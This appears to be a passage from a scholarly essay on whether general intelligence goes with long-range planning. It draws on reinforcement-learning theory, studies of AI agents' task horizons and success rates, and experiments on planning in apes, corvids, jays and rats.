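An agent that knows little about its surroundings may do better with a short planning horizon, even if it has unlimited computing power. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. The task's discount factor determines how much later rewards really count. The other, γ, is a setting the agent uses when it plans, and it determines the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This horizon is the sum of the weights γᵗ that the agent gives to rewards *t* steps away.

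Let H be the agent's effective horizon and H* the task's. The agent knows the rewards but has to estimate where each action leads, from *n* observations of every action in every state. It then computes the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, for this estimated model. Its loss is the amount by which that policy falls short of the best possible one in the real environment. The bound that Jiang and colleagues prove is easier to read when rewritten in terms of horizons:

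$$\text{loss} \le R_{\max}\,(H^{*} - H) \;+\; 2R_{\max}H^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}} .$$

R_max is the largest reward available in one step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the agent's horizon, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as H grows. The second is the loss from planning with a faulty model, and it grows at least as fast as the square of H. If we treat the logarithm as fixed, the bound is lowest at a horizon proportional to √n, so an agent needs four times as much data to justify planning twice as far ahead.

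The second term reflects overfitting, or reading too much into limited data. At γ = 0 the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so mistakes about what happens next can't mislead it. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be the best under some model of the world, so an error in the agent's model can easily lead it to choose the wrong policy.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, each with a true discount factor of 0.99. They gave their agents between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The best γ for planning averaged between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, which gives a horizon of two or three steps, compared with 100 for the task itself. In almost all the environments, the best γ rose with the amount of data. In a larger problem, where the agent could only sample from a perfect simulator, the best search depth also increased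 as the number of simulated runs went from 5,000 to 100,000.

Recent planning systems show a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a trained planner on four simulated control tasks, changing only its planning horizon. The best horizons were between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the planner scored 9% to 86% lower than at its usual horizon on three of the four tasks. But better short-term predictions don't guarantee better long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task, and the version that best predicted the next step was the worst at planning over a long horizon. The versions also differed in how much context they received, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

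On this argument, an agent needs an accurate model for its long plans to succeed, but not to make them. An agent with a poor model can still plan ten years ahead, though badly, and we would expect evolution or training to shorten its horizon. Accuracy comes from experience as well as intelligence. An old crow may know its territory better than a cleverer newcomer, and would then have reason to plan further ahead there. General intelligence matters if, across many environments, it lets an agent learn a more accurate model from the same amount of experience.

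An accurate model isn't sufficient for long-range planning either. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of the environment that limit how much an agent with a correct model loses by looking only a few steps ahead. Where that loss is small, the agent has little reason to look further.

### World models in agents with multi-step goals

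Jiang and colleagues ask how far ahead an agent should plan with a given model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at multi-step goals must have learned a world model.

Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to fix a machine by carrying out a series of repairs, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem covers agents that achieve every goal up to depth *n* at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is the failure rate. For any such agent, one can work out from its choices alone a prediction P̂ of each transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

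$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

If an event follows an action half the time and the agent is half as successful as the best possible agent, the bound is 1/√(n − 1). It is useless at depth 2, where it allows an error as large as 1, but it falls to 0.1 at depth 101 and to 0.01 at depth 10,001. An agent that fails often can therefore still contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

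The proof relies on choices between incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes lights a lamp, and an agent must choose between getting the lamp to light more than 60 times in 100 presses and getting it to light 60 times or fewer. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. An observer can estimate how often the button works by changing the threshold and noting where the agent switches. The agent could not choose well at every threshold unless its policy contained this information in some form.

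Richens and colleagues prove that agents pursuing only immediate results need no such model. They construct an agent that chooses optimally for its next step whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its behaviour. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could achieve deeper goals and yielded more accurate models, with average errors falling roughly as 1/√n. This held even though every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's conditions.

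Those conditions are restrictive. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, the agent must see the whole state, and its policy must not be random. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out death and any other irreversible mistake. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to random policies, and shows that even less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

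Other gaps matter more for Dung's prediction. "General" here means able to achieve many goals in one environment, so a robot that can go anywhere in a single maze might qualify. Legg and Hutter would require success in many environments. Depth counts sub-goals and ignores time, so an agent heading for one distant state has a goal of depth 1, even though the goal isn't immediate. Neither theorem settles whether such an agent needs a model. A migrating bird may be roughly this kind of agent.

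Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result implies that an agent needs knowledge of its environment to succeed at a wide range of multi-step goals. It needs general intelligence only to the extent that acquiring this knowledge requires it, which is plausible for an animal in a changing world but less so for a machine whose designer supplies the model. Knowledge isn't sufficient for success either, since an agent can have a good model and search it badly.

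### Compounding errors

An agent that has made a plan must still carry it out. If every step must succeed and each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing *n* steps is pⁿ, which falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. An agent has even odds of finishing about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, and about 693 at 99.9%. So cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible plan about ten times longer, whereas ten times as much computing power extended an exhaustive search by only one step. If general intelligence makes errors rarer, small differences in intelligence could produce large differences in the length of the plans that agents complete.

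The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to tasks measured in time. For Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent's hazard is its chance of failing in the next minute, given that it hasn't failed yet, with minutes counted by how long a human would take. If the hazard is constant, success falls exponentially:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}} .$$

T₅₀, the 50% horizon, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should therefore be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that AI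 models' 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The model doesn't hold if the agent can correct errors, because a failed step need not end the attempt. Suppose an agent with 99% reliability per step always notices a failure and can try the step once more. Both tries fail only once in 10,000 steps, so the agent now has even odds of finishing about 6,931 steps instead of 69. Its chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but much more slowly than the reliability of single attempts would suggest. The decline is no longer exponential if repair gets easier as the work proceeds, for instance because the agent can run and test a half-finished program, or if one late check catches mistakes from every earlier stage.

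People do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. Ord notes that the humans in the same measurements had about a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours and were still above 20% at 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, the rate at 12 hours should be 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours, so the gap is wider than he suggests. He thinks people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he also says the pattern could come from pooling people of different abilities.

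In February 2026 he withdrew the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton that uses the Weibull curve, which in terms of the 50% horizon is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k} .$$

The hazard is constant when *k* = 1 and falls over the course of a task when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates are about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans. The consequences for agents with the same 50% horizon are large:

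| *k* | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at eight times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.32 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (AI models) | 0.15 | 35% | 9% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 0.05 | 41% | 22% |

The value of *k* changed little as AI models improved. Better models had a lower hazard throughout a task, as we would expect if capability mainly reduces errors. Ord sees a remaining gap between models and people in how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

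But a falling curve of this kind doesn't show that an agent's hazard falls during a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The overall success rate is then 72% at 10 minutes. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply about 4% at 100 minutes, but the actual figure is 25% because nearly all the successes by then come from the easier tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even a hazard that rises within each task can produce a curve of the kind Hamilton fitted. Running the same tasks repeatedly can help to distinguish a falling hazard from a mix of easier and harder tasks, but only under further assumptions. One is that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's experiments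 with two AI models contradict this.

Errors compound over the steps of a long plan, so an agent must either make few errors or correct them well to complete it. Neither ability has to come from general intelligence, since a machine tool can repeat one operation millions of times without fault. General intelligence is more likely to be needed when the steps are unfamiliar and the agent has to recognise that something has gone wrong. It is not sufficient for long-range planning, because the ability to carry out a plan reliably does not give an agent a reason to adopt a distant goal.

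### Unpredictable futures

More intelligence helps with long plans only if the distant future is predictable enough to plan for. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that it often isn't. They grant that AI systems may come to process information far better than people do, and that some may make plans lasting years. But they argue that better information processing brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens, because the world contains many interacting agents and behaves chaotically. They therefore expect AI systems to gain a bigger advantage over humans as engineers than as chief executives, especially if the human executives have AI engineers working for them.

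Their main analogy is weather forecasting. Heavy computation improves forecasts over days to weeks, but beyond that it does little better than simple rules because errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring the initial conditions a thousand times more precisely extends it by only about twenty. One forecaster can therefore be much better than another and still predict only slightly further ahead.

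Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists 1.0, but heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 and mayors only 0.6. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

This is weak evidence. The scores show who enters an occupation, which depends on grades, ambition and connections, and they don't measure how far ahead anyone plans. Barak and Edelman also rely on their own judgement of which jobs have long horizons. One reader of the essay objected that mathematicians pursue programmes lasting decades while many companies think about the next quarter. Among company heads, the scores also rise with firm size, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest,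 as we would expect if intelligence is linked to long-range decisions and bigger firms require more of them.

AI systems that learn from reward face a separate obstacle. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10% chance of a dead end per step, a system reaches a reward 50 steps away in about one attempt out of 200, and learns almost nothing from the rest. Training over long horizons therefore takes many attempts, however capable the system may become at other things. The obstacle is smaller when rewards arrive along the way, or when the system starts with enough skill to avoid most dead ends.

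The argument from unpredictability suggests that general intelligence isn't sufficient for long plans, but doesn't settle whether it is necessary. In Barak and Edelman's sketch, the skill needed for a good forecast rises with the horizon until the future becomes unpredictable. General intelligence and planning length could therefore be strongly correlated among less capable agents and more weakly correlated among the most capable. Long plans also don't always depend on detailed forecasts. A student who wants to become a doctor can't predict her exam questions or future colleagues, but she can keep the goal for ten years and revise the steps as she goes.

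### Habitats where planning pays

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used computer simulations to test how much planning helps an animal survive in different surroundings. The simulated prey has to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, which takes at least fourteen moves, while a predator that is on average 1.5 times as fast chases it.

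One kind of prey plans before every move by simulating its own possible moves and the predator's responses, then choosing the action with the best expected result. Mugan and MacIver varied the number of future states it could simulate from 1 to 5,000. The other kind follows habits, repeating whole routes that have worked before, even if the predator does something new. As explained earlier, planning takes a lot of computation. With four directions available, simulating 5,000 future states lets the prey look only six moves ahead, whereas the computation needed to follow a habit doesn't grow with distance.

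In simulations of open environments like midwater, prey that planned survived more often when they could see further, but prey that followed habits did just as well at every visual range. On simulated land, planning beat habit only when the amount of clutter was intermediate, with open and closed patches side by side as in a savanna. There the prey could hide, wait and double back, and the right choice depended on what the predator had just done. With little clutter or a lot, successful routes were so alike that habit worked as well as planning. Even in the patchy environments, planners that could see at most five cells ahead survived no more often than habit-followers that could see far.

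Mugan and MacIver connect long-range planning with the move of vertebrates onto land about 380 million years ago, which increased their visual range roughly a hundredfold. *A short natural history of mental time travels* describes a fish's horizon as "a few swim strokes away". Ecology might therefore determine how far ahead a species plans. An intelligent animal in murky water would gain little from planning far ahead, so general intelligence would not be enough to produce it. Foresight may even vary from moment to moment, since prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas survived about as often as prey that planned all the time.

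These simulations measure the benefit of planning but don't show whether it would evolve, because nothing in them reproduces or mutates. They favour planning by giving the prey a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, but they also favour habit by starting the habits from routes that the planner discovered. Escaping a predator within a few dozen moves is also very different from storing food for winter. A fish that gains nothing from planning its escape might still gain from planning where to feed.

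Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation goals could be enough to require a world model if an animal has to succeed without practice, perhaps because failure would kill it. Biologists would then not need to appeal to special environments to explain such models. This view of habitat differs from Mugan and MacIver's but is compatible with it, because their habit-following prey starts with routes that already work, while an animal facing new goals has no such routes to repeat.

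Habitat doesn't seem to be sufficient for long planning either. Mugan and MacIver point out that many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that reptiles plan. They suspect that mammals and birds have overcome an additional constraint. Because the computation needed for planning grows exponentially, they suggest that the ability may be associated with absolute brain size and with the faster neural computation of warm-blooded animals. On this account, how much an animal plans depends on both how useful planning is in its habitat and how much planning its brain can support. Intelligence and planning could then be correlated across species partly because patchy land and long views favoured both, even if greater intelligence did not itself lengthen an animal's plans.

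## Experiments on planning for the future in animals

Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey planned only a few moves ahead. Dung's prediction concerns much longer time scales. The best-known experiments on real animals test planning from a few minutes to a night ahead.

Researchers usually set a stricter standard in these experiments than the definition of planning used so far. They want the animal to act while the reward is out of sight and, ideally, before it feels the need that the reward will satisfy. A hungry rat that works out the best route through a maze is planning for a need it already feels. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can plan for needs they don't yet feel. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* gives the example of buying a week's groceries when you aren't hungry.

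The hypothesis rests on the idea that an animal able to experience a future scene in its imagination should also feel some of the wants that go with it, and that those wants can then affect what it does now (Thom and Clayton, 2015, *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*). It concerns which needs an animal can act on, not how far ahead the animal can plan. An animal could refute it by preparing for thirst it won't feel for another ten minutes, but not by working all day for food it wants the whole time.

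The usual experimental design goes back to Wolfgang Köhler, a psychologist who studied chimpanzees (not the Köhler of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis). According to *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), he proposed putting a reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, and letting the animal into the two rooms at different times. Psychologists now call such a task a spoon test, after an Estonian folktale about a girl who dreams that she can't eat the dessert at a party because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed.

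### Apes that save and make tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported the first such test to attract wide attention. Three bonobos and three orangutans learned to get grapes out of an apparatus by inserting a plastic tube. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and left the tube and three useless objects in the room with each ape. After five minutes the ape had to leave for a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any objects it left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, which was now open. It could get the grapes only if it had taken the tube to the waiting room and brought it back.

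According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, the apes succeeded in 7 of 16 trials on average, with individual scores from 2 to 15. Random choice would have produced the right object about 4 times. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then waited 14 hours overnight and still succeeded about half the time. In a further experiment, the apes needed a hook, and they chose it more often than at baseline even when the apparatus was out of sight.

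Daniel Povinelli, who also studies ape cognition, was not persuaded. The apes had trained with the tube but not with the other objects, which, he told Science News, "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most of the apes also didn't bring the tube back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were gradually learning to associate it with grapes.

Mulcahy and Call included a control for this. Apes new to the experiment were rewarded for returning with the hook but no longer had a task to use it on. They rarely brought it, about twice in 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call argued that if apes carried tools only because carrying them had paid off, these apes should have learned to do it too. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, replies that the control made the association harder to learn, because the reward came long after the ape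 picked up the hook and the ape never used the hook to get it. On his account, these apes should do badly too, so their failure doesn't rule out associative learning.

In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath let two chimpanzees and an orangutan choose between a piece of favourite fruit to eat at once and a hose that would let them drink fruit soup 70 minutes later. The apes tended to take the hose. This requires delay of gratification as well as foresight, but it might also mean only that the hose had become attractive in itself. The Osvaths tested for this. If the apes simply found a tool attractive, they should value several identical ones more than one. *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use* (Bräuer and Call, 2015) reports that they did not when one was enough for the job.

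Another objection, from William Roberts and Miranda Feeney, is that an ape may understand what a tool is good for and take it without expecting to use it in an hour. Bräuer and Call tried to address this by giving 25 apes (14 chimpanzees, 7 orangutans and 4 bonobos) two soft wooden boards, which they had to split into sticks, instead of ready-made tools. For eight minutes, each ape could see the apparatus but not reach into it. The ape then had either 120 or 50 seconds to push grapes out of eight tubes, and could use each stick only once. In one control condition, only one tube held a grape, and in the other, the grapes lay on a table where the ape needed no stick.

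The apes prepared sticks mainly when they needed them, which is hard to explain if they were responding only to the boards. But with eight grapes waiting, they prepared fewer than two sticks per trial, and they didn't prepare more when their time with the apparatus was shortened. The most skilful apes could make a stick in 5 to 10 seconds, or eight in 40 to 80 seconds, so they had little reason to work in advance when they had two minutes with the apparatus, but they did have a reason when they had only 50 seconds. The apes seem to have expected to need a stick without working out how many they would need. The experiment was also not a spoon test, because the apparatus and the grapes were in view throughout, and the wait was much shorter than in the earlier experiments.

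Experiments on saving items for a later exchange have given less consistent results. *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), by Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck, reports that chimpanzees did not save a token that a human would later trade for food, although three of them did save tools. Dufour and Sterck suggested that chimpanzees plan only when the outcome depends solely on their own behaviour. Osvath and Persson then tried a similar exchange with two chimpanzees and two orangutans that were used to trading with people, and found that both species could do it. With only four animals, the study could not establish how common this ability is among apes.

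The chimpanzees' failure is hard to reconcile with the view that apes simply collect whatever has brought food before. Osvath and Persson point out that the chimpanzees had been rewarded for the token many times and knew its value in an immediate trade, yet left it behind when they had to wait. Capuchins and Tonkean macaques have failed the same kind of exchange. Long-tailed macaques did not save a tool for later without extensive step-by-step training.

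### Ravens and Lind's associative model

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) gave the spoon test to five ravens, all hand-raised, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ravens offer new clues about how animal intelligence evolved* (2017). The birds learned to drop a stone into a box that released food, and to trade a bottle cap to a human for food. They then chose from a tray that held the useful object and three distractors, and could use their choice 15 minutes later or, in another experiment, 17 hours later. In some trials the tray also held a bit of dog kibble, a small reward that the raven could eat at once. The ravens usually chose the stone or the cap, and almost always did in the last two experiments, one with the 17-hour delay and one with no delay.

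The result at first impressed even people who later criticised it. Jonathan Redshaw told Scientific American that the capacity for flexible planning may have evolved at least twice, in lineages that split around 320 million years ago. Later that year he, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf published a commentary that raised simpler explanations. Hampton (2019) wrote more bluntly, in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, that the report "does not demonstrate planning in ravens". The critics' main worry is that so much rewarded training may have made the ravens value the stone or the cap above anything else on the tray, whatever they expected to happen next.

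Osvath and Kabadayi stood by their conclusion in a reply titled *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that one cannot currently sense, in domains for which one has no predisposition. Lind's paper shows that an animal could meet this definition without imagining anything.

In Lind's model, an animal in situation S performs behaviour B and ends up in situation S′. It keeps two kinds of memory. One, *v*, is the value of performing a behaviour in a situation. The other, *w*, is the value that a situation has acquired because of what tends to follow it. After each step the animal updates both:

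$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B}), \qquad \Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S).$$

Here *u* is inborn value, which food has and stones don't, and α is the learning rate. The animal then chooses each available behaviour with a probability proportional to exp(βv), so it usually takes the most valuable option but sometimes explores.

Lind sets α to 0.2, β to 1, the value of the good food to 6, and every *v* to 1 at the start. This example assumes that no object has acquired any value yet and ignores the small cost Lind attaches to each action. On its first training trial, a raven takes the stone, comes to the box, drops the stone in and eats. Taking the stone leads to the box, which is worth nothing yet, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. The box leads to food, so the box's value rises from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone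 leads to a box worth 1.2, so the value of taking the stone rises to 0.88. It reaches 3.15 after eight trials and 5.98 after 35, almost the value of the food.

The distractors lose value over the same period. If the raven handles each one five times without reward, the value of taking one falls from 1 to 0.33. The table shows the calculated outcome when the raven then chooses among the trained object and three distractors. The last column shows the outcome without the second memory, *w*.

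| Training trials | Value of taking the object | Chance of choosing it | Chance without *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 1.14 | 43% | 29% |
| 8 | 3.15 | 85% | 22% |
| 35 | 5.98 | 99% | 19% |

The ravens had 35 training trials with the bottle cap and at least eight with the stone. Lind gives the kibble a value of 2, so even a raven that had learned the kibble's full value would choose the cap 97% of the time. In the model, the raven makes this choice because it values the cap more than the kibble, though an observer would see a bird resisting the kibble to get a meal the next day.

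Without *w*, the object never becomes attractive, because taking it is never immediately followed by food. Lind argues that researchers who claim to have excluded associative learning have often excluded only this simpler kind, which lacks *w*.

The model also explains why the ravens did so well after 17 hours. The values are stored in long-term memory and the length of the delay doesn't affect the choice, so a raven should take the cap as readily before a week's delay as before a minute's. If Lind is right, success after 17 hours shows that the bird remembers the cap's value and can keep the cap, but not that it plans 17 hours ahead.

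Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment, with the same settings for ravens and apes. The simulated ravens outperformed the simulated apes, as the real ones had, because they received more training and had learned that the distractors were useless. Scores on spoon tests may therefore be a poor basis for ranking species.

The fit is far from perfect. The simulation underestimates the ravens' scores with the stone, and the real birds' scores fell further than the simulated ones in the token trials with kibble. It fits the apes' control condition worst. Lind also had to assume the animals' starting values and how often the ravens had handled the distractors. He concludes only that one cannot rule out associative learning, which seems right. He suggests that future tests should withhold rewards, as devaluation experiments do, so that the animals can't learn the right answer during the test.

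The ravens would still be planning in Dung's minimal sense, since Lind's simulated raven learns the instrumental value of a stone much as the Q-learner learned the value of its door. The disagreement is about whether real ravens also predict what will happen. Prediction matters for long plans because learned values alone are little help when conditions change.

### Crows that must choose the right tool

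The obvious remedy is a test in which all the tools have been valuable before, so that only the coming task determines which one is useful. There is good evidence that this test is harder. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which children under five chose at random between two objects that were both valuable, even though they remembered the problem that only one of them would solve.

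Boeckle and colleagues included researchers from both sides of the dispute, among them Suddendorf, and preregistered their design. Their New Caledonian crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform and a hook with a food dispenser. The birds then learned a fixed schedule, in which a crow saw a baited apparatus for a minute and moved next door. Five minutes later it chose among the three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple, and after another ten minutes it could take its choice back to the apparatus.

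This training always used the tube. When the tube held meat, the crow's best choice was the stick. When it held only apple, the best choice was the meat offered among the objects. In the test, the crow saw either the platform or the dispenser, neither of which it had seen as part of this schedule. A crow that chose based on past reward should have taken the stick, since the stick had earned it the most food in training.

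Nine crows began the training, and four completed it. Three of these four passed the test, choosing correctly in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth scored 3. Random choice among the five objects would give 2 on average. The birds may have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, which would raise the chance level to one in three, but the same three crows still did significantly better than that.

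This experiment is much better evidence of foresight than the raven study. The simplest version of Lind's account cannot explain the crows' choices, because no fixed ranking of the tools would produce them. Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that other associative explanations are still possible. Seeing the platform might bring the stone to mind, so that five minutes later the crow picks the stone without expecting to return to the platform. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow to see whether the crow then takes the apple instead. The two test problems also alternated, so a crow that had learned to switch tools after each success could have scored well without remembering which problem it had seen.

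*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019) tested the same species on problems with more steps, in which the first tool was useful only for getting another tool. Each stage was out of sight of the others, and a second apparatus containing a useless tool could mislead the crows. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review, describes the crows as planning up to three steps ahead, taking the first tool to the right apparatus, using it to get the second, and using the second to get food.

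### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

Tool experiments barely test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because an ape that will want grapes in an hour probably wants them now too. Experiments on food-storing birds test it better, because researchers can control how hungry a bird is both when it stores food and when it eats it.

Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues (2007) tested eight western scrub-jays. For six days, each jay spent the first two hours of the morning in one of two compartments, one that always had food and one that never did. For the rest of the day, the bird could eat freely. On the sixth evening, it received whole pine nuts and for the first time could store them in either compartment. The jays put most of them in the compartment that had no food in the mornings, as the science journalist Susan Milius reported. In a second experiment, one compartment provided peanuts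 in the morning and the other kibble, and the jays stored more of each food where it had been missing.

In the same year, Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Clayton separated present from future wants in another way. A jay that has just eaten its fill of one food wants less of it but still wants others. Correia and colleagues used this to make scrub-jays want little of a food when they stored it but want it again when they came back for it. The jays still stored the food they would want later. Lucy Cheke and Clayton found the same in Eurasian jays in 2012. If the birds were anticipating those wants, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is false.

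*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes two other explanations. The first is that when a jay recovers its food, it remembers how it stored it, and later repeats whatever turned out well. That could explain the experiments with satiated birds, which ran for several rounds. It can't explain Raby's result, because her jays stored food only once, before they could learn from the outcome.

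The second explanation is that jays tend to store food where they have seen little of that kind of food before. This would spread their supplies more evenly, so a thief that found one store would get less. A jay with this tendency could store food in the compartment where it had been given no breakfast without planning for the next morning. Both explanations are needed to account for all the results.

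Amodio and colleagues devised an experiment in which planning and this tendency to spread food would lead to different choices. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, and food was available every other day. Consider a bird that found food on the first day:

| Compartment | Days visited | Days with food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 3, 9 |

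On day 10 the animal should expect to be in compartment 1 without food, so if it plans for the next day, it should store food there. If it prefers places where food has been scarce, it should choose compartment 2.

The birds did neither consistently. Six jays completed the test, and the best explanation of their behaviour was that they ignored the difference between compartments. Amodio and colleagues put the probability of this explanation at 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the tendency to spread food and 0.002 for planning. An earlier version of the experiment with two kinds of food had given an equally clear null result.

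This does not refute Raby's study, because the species was different, the visits lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours, and each bird had only one test. The birds also had to learn a changing timetable, which is much harder than learning that one compartment never has breakfast. Amodio and colleagues conclude that their results exclude very large effects of either kind but perhaps not smaller ones.

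But a similar experiment with Canada jays did not reproduce Raby's finding, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review from May 2025. Outside the crow family, *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail tests of acting for a future need, while squirrel monkeys have passed. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is in doubt, but the evidence against it comes from small groups of animals from a handful of species, and most of it can still be explained in other ways.

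### Two-step choices in rats, and apes in the wild

A task with a far shorter horizon provides better evidence that an animal predicts outcomes. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody (2017) trained rats to choose between two ports, A and B. Choosing A usually led to a reward port on one side and occasionally to the one on the other side, and B did the reverse. The side more likely to give a reward changed from time to time without warning.

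Unusual trials give the best evidence of whether a rat is planning. If a rat chooses A, ends up on the side that B normally leads to, and gets a reward there, it will choose A again if it just repeats rewarded choices, but switch to B if it uses its knowledge of where each port leads. The rats mostly behaved like planners, and did so less when the researchers temporarily silenced part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. A heavily trained rat might instead have learned a rule that produces the same behavior, such as choosing B whenever the side it normally leads to is giving rewards. But because each rat completed so many trials, the researchers could compare different learning strategies in much more detail than is possible with ten choices by a crow. However, the whole sequence takes seconds, so the task doesn't test planning over longer periods.

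Field studies cover longer periods but control much less. Karline Janmaat and colleagues (2014) followed five wild female chimpanzees for a total of 275 days. The chimpanzees set off earlier in the morning when competition from other species made the fruit they were heading for likely to disappear. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020), they also seemed to build their night nests in the direction of the tree where they would feed in the morning. A chimpanzee that nests near good fruit may be thinking about its next meal, or it may just like to be near good fruit. That preference does not explain the early starts as easily, although the chimpanzees could have learned from experience that they miss out on figs when they sleep late.

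The evidence for orangutans comes from the loud "long calls" of adult males. The primatologist Carel van Schaik told Science News in 2006 that these calls often indicate which way the orangutan will travel a couple of hours later. In 2013 he and his colleagues reported that evening calls predicted the direction of travel the next day. This is a long interval for a wild, untrained animal. But a male already heading north may face north when he calls and continue north in the morning without having chosen a destination.

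One zoo chimpanzee, who habitually threw stones at visitors, began to gather projectiles and hide them under hay before the visitors arrived. This behaviour is less easily explained by routine. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, stress that he was helping to bring about a future event, not just preparing for one that regularly recurred. The case is striking, but it involves only one animal, and no experimenter controlled what he had learned beforehand.

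### Migration, hibernation and inherited foresight

The longest intervals between an animal's behaviour and its benefit occur in the wild rather than in experiments. Clark's nutcrackers live through a long winter mainly on food they stored the previous season. Marmots fatten up months before they need the fat, and many birds leave for the tropics before their food runs out. If these animals are planning, a nutcracker plans much further ahead than any ape in a laboratory, and Dung's correlation looks doubtful.

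Animals that migrate, build nests or hoard food are usually said not to be planning. The National Wildlife Federation's *Planning for a Hungry Day* (2007) calls these behaviors automatic responses to innate or environmental cues. A marmot in its first autumn has never seen a winter, so it can't have learned that fat will be useful in one. Its fattening therefore doesn't meet Butlin's condition that planning be learned, and neither does following an inherited migration route.

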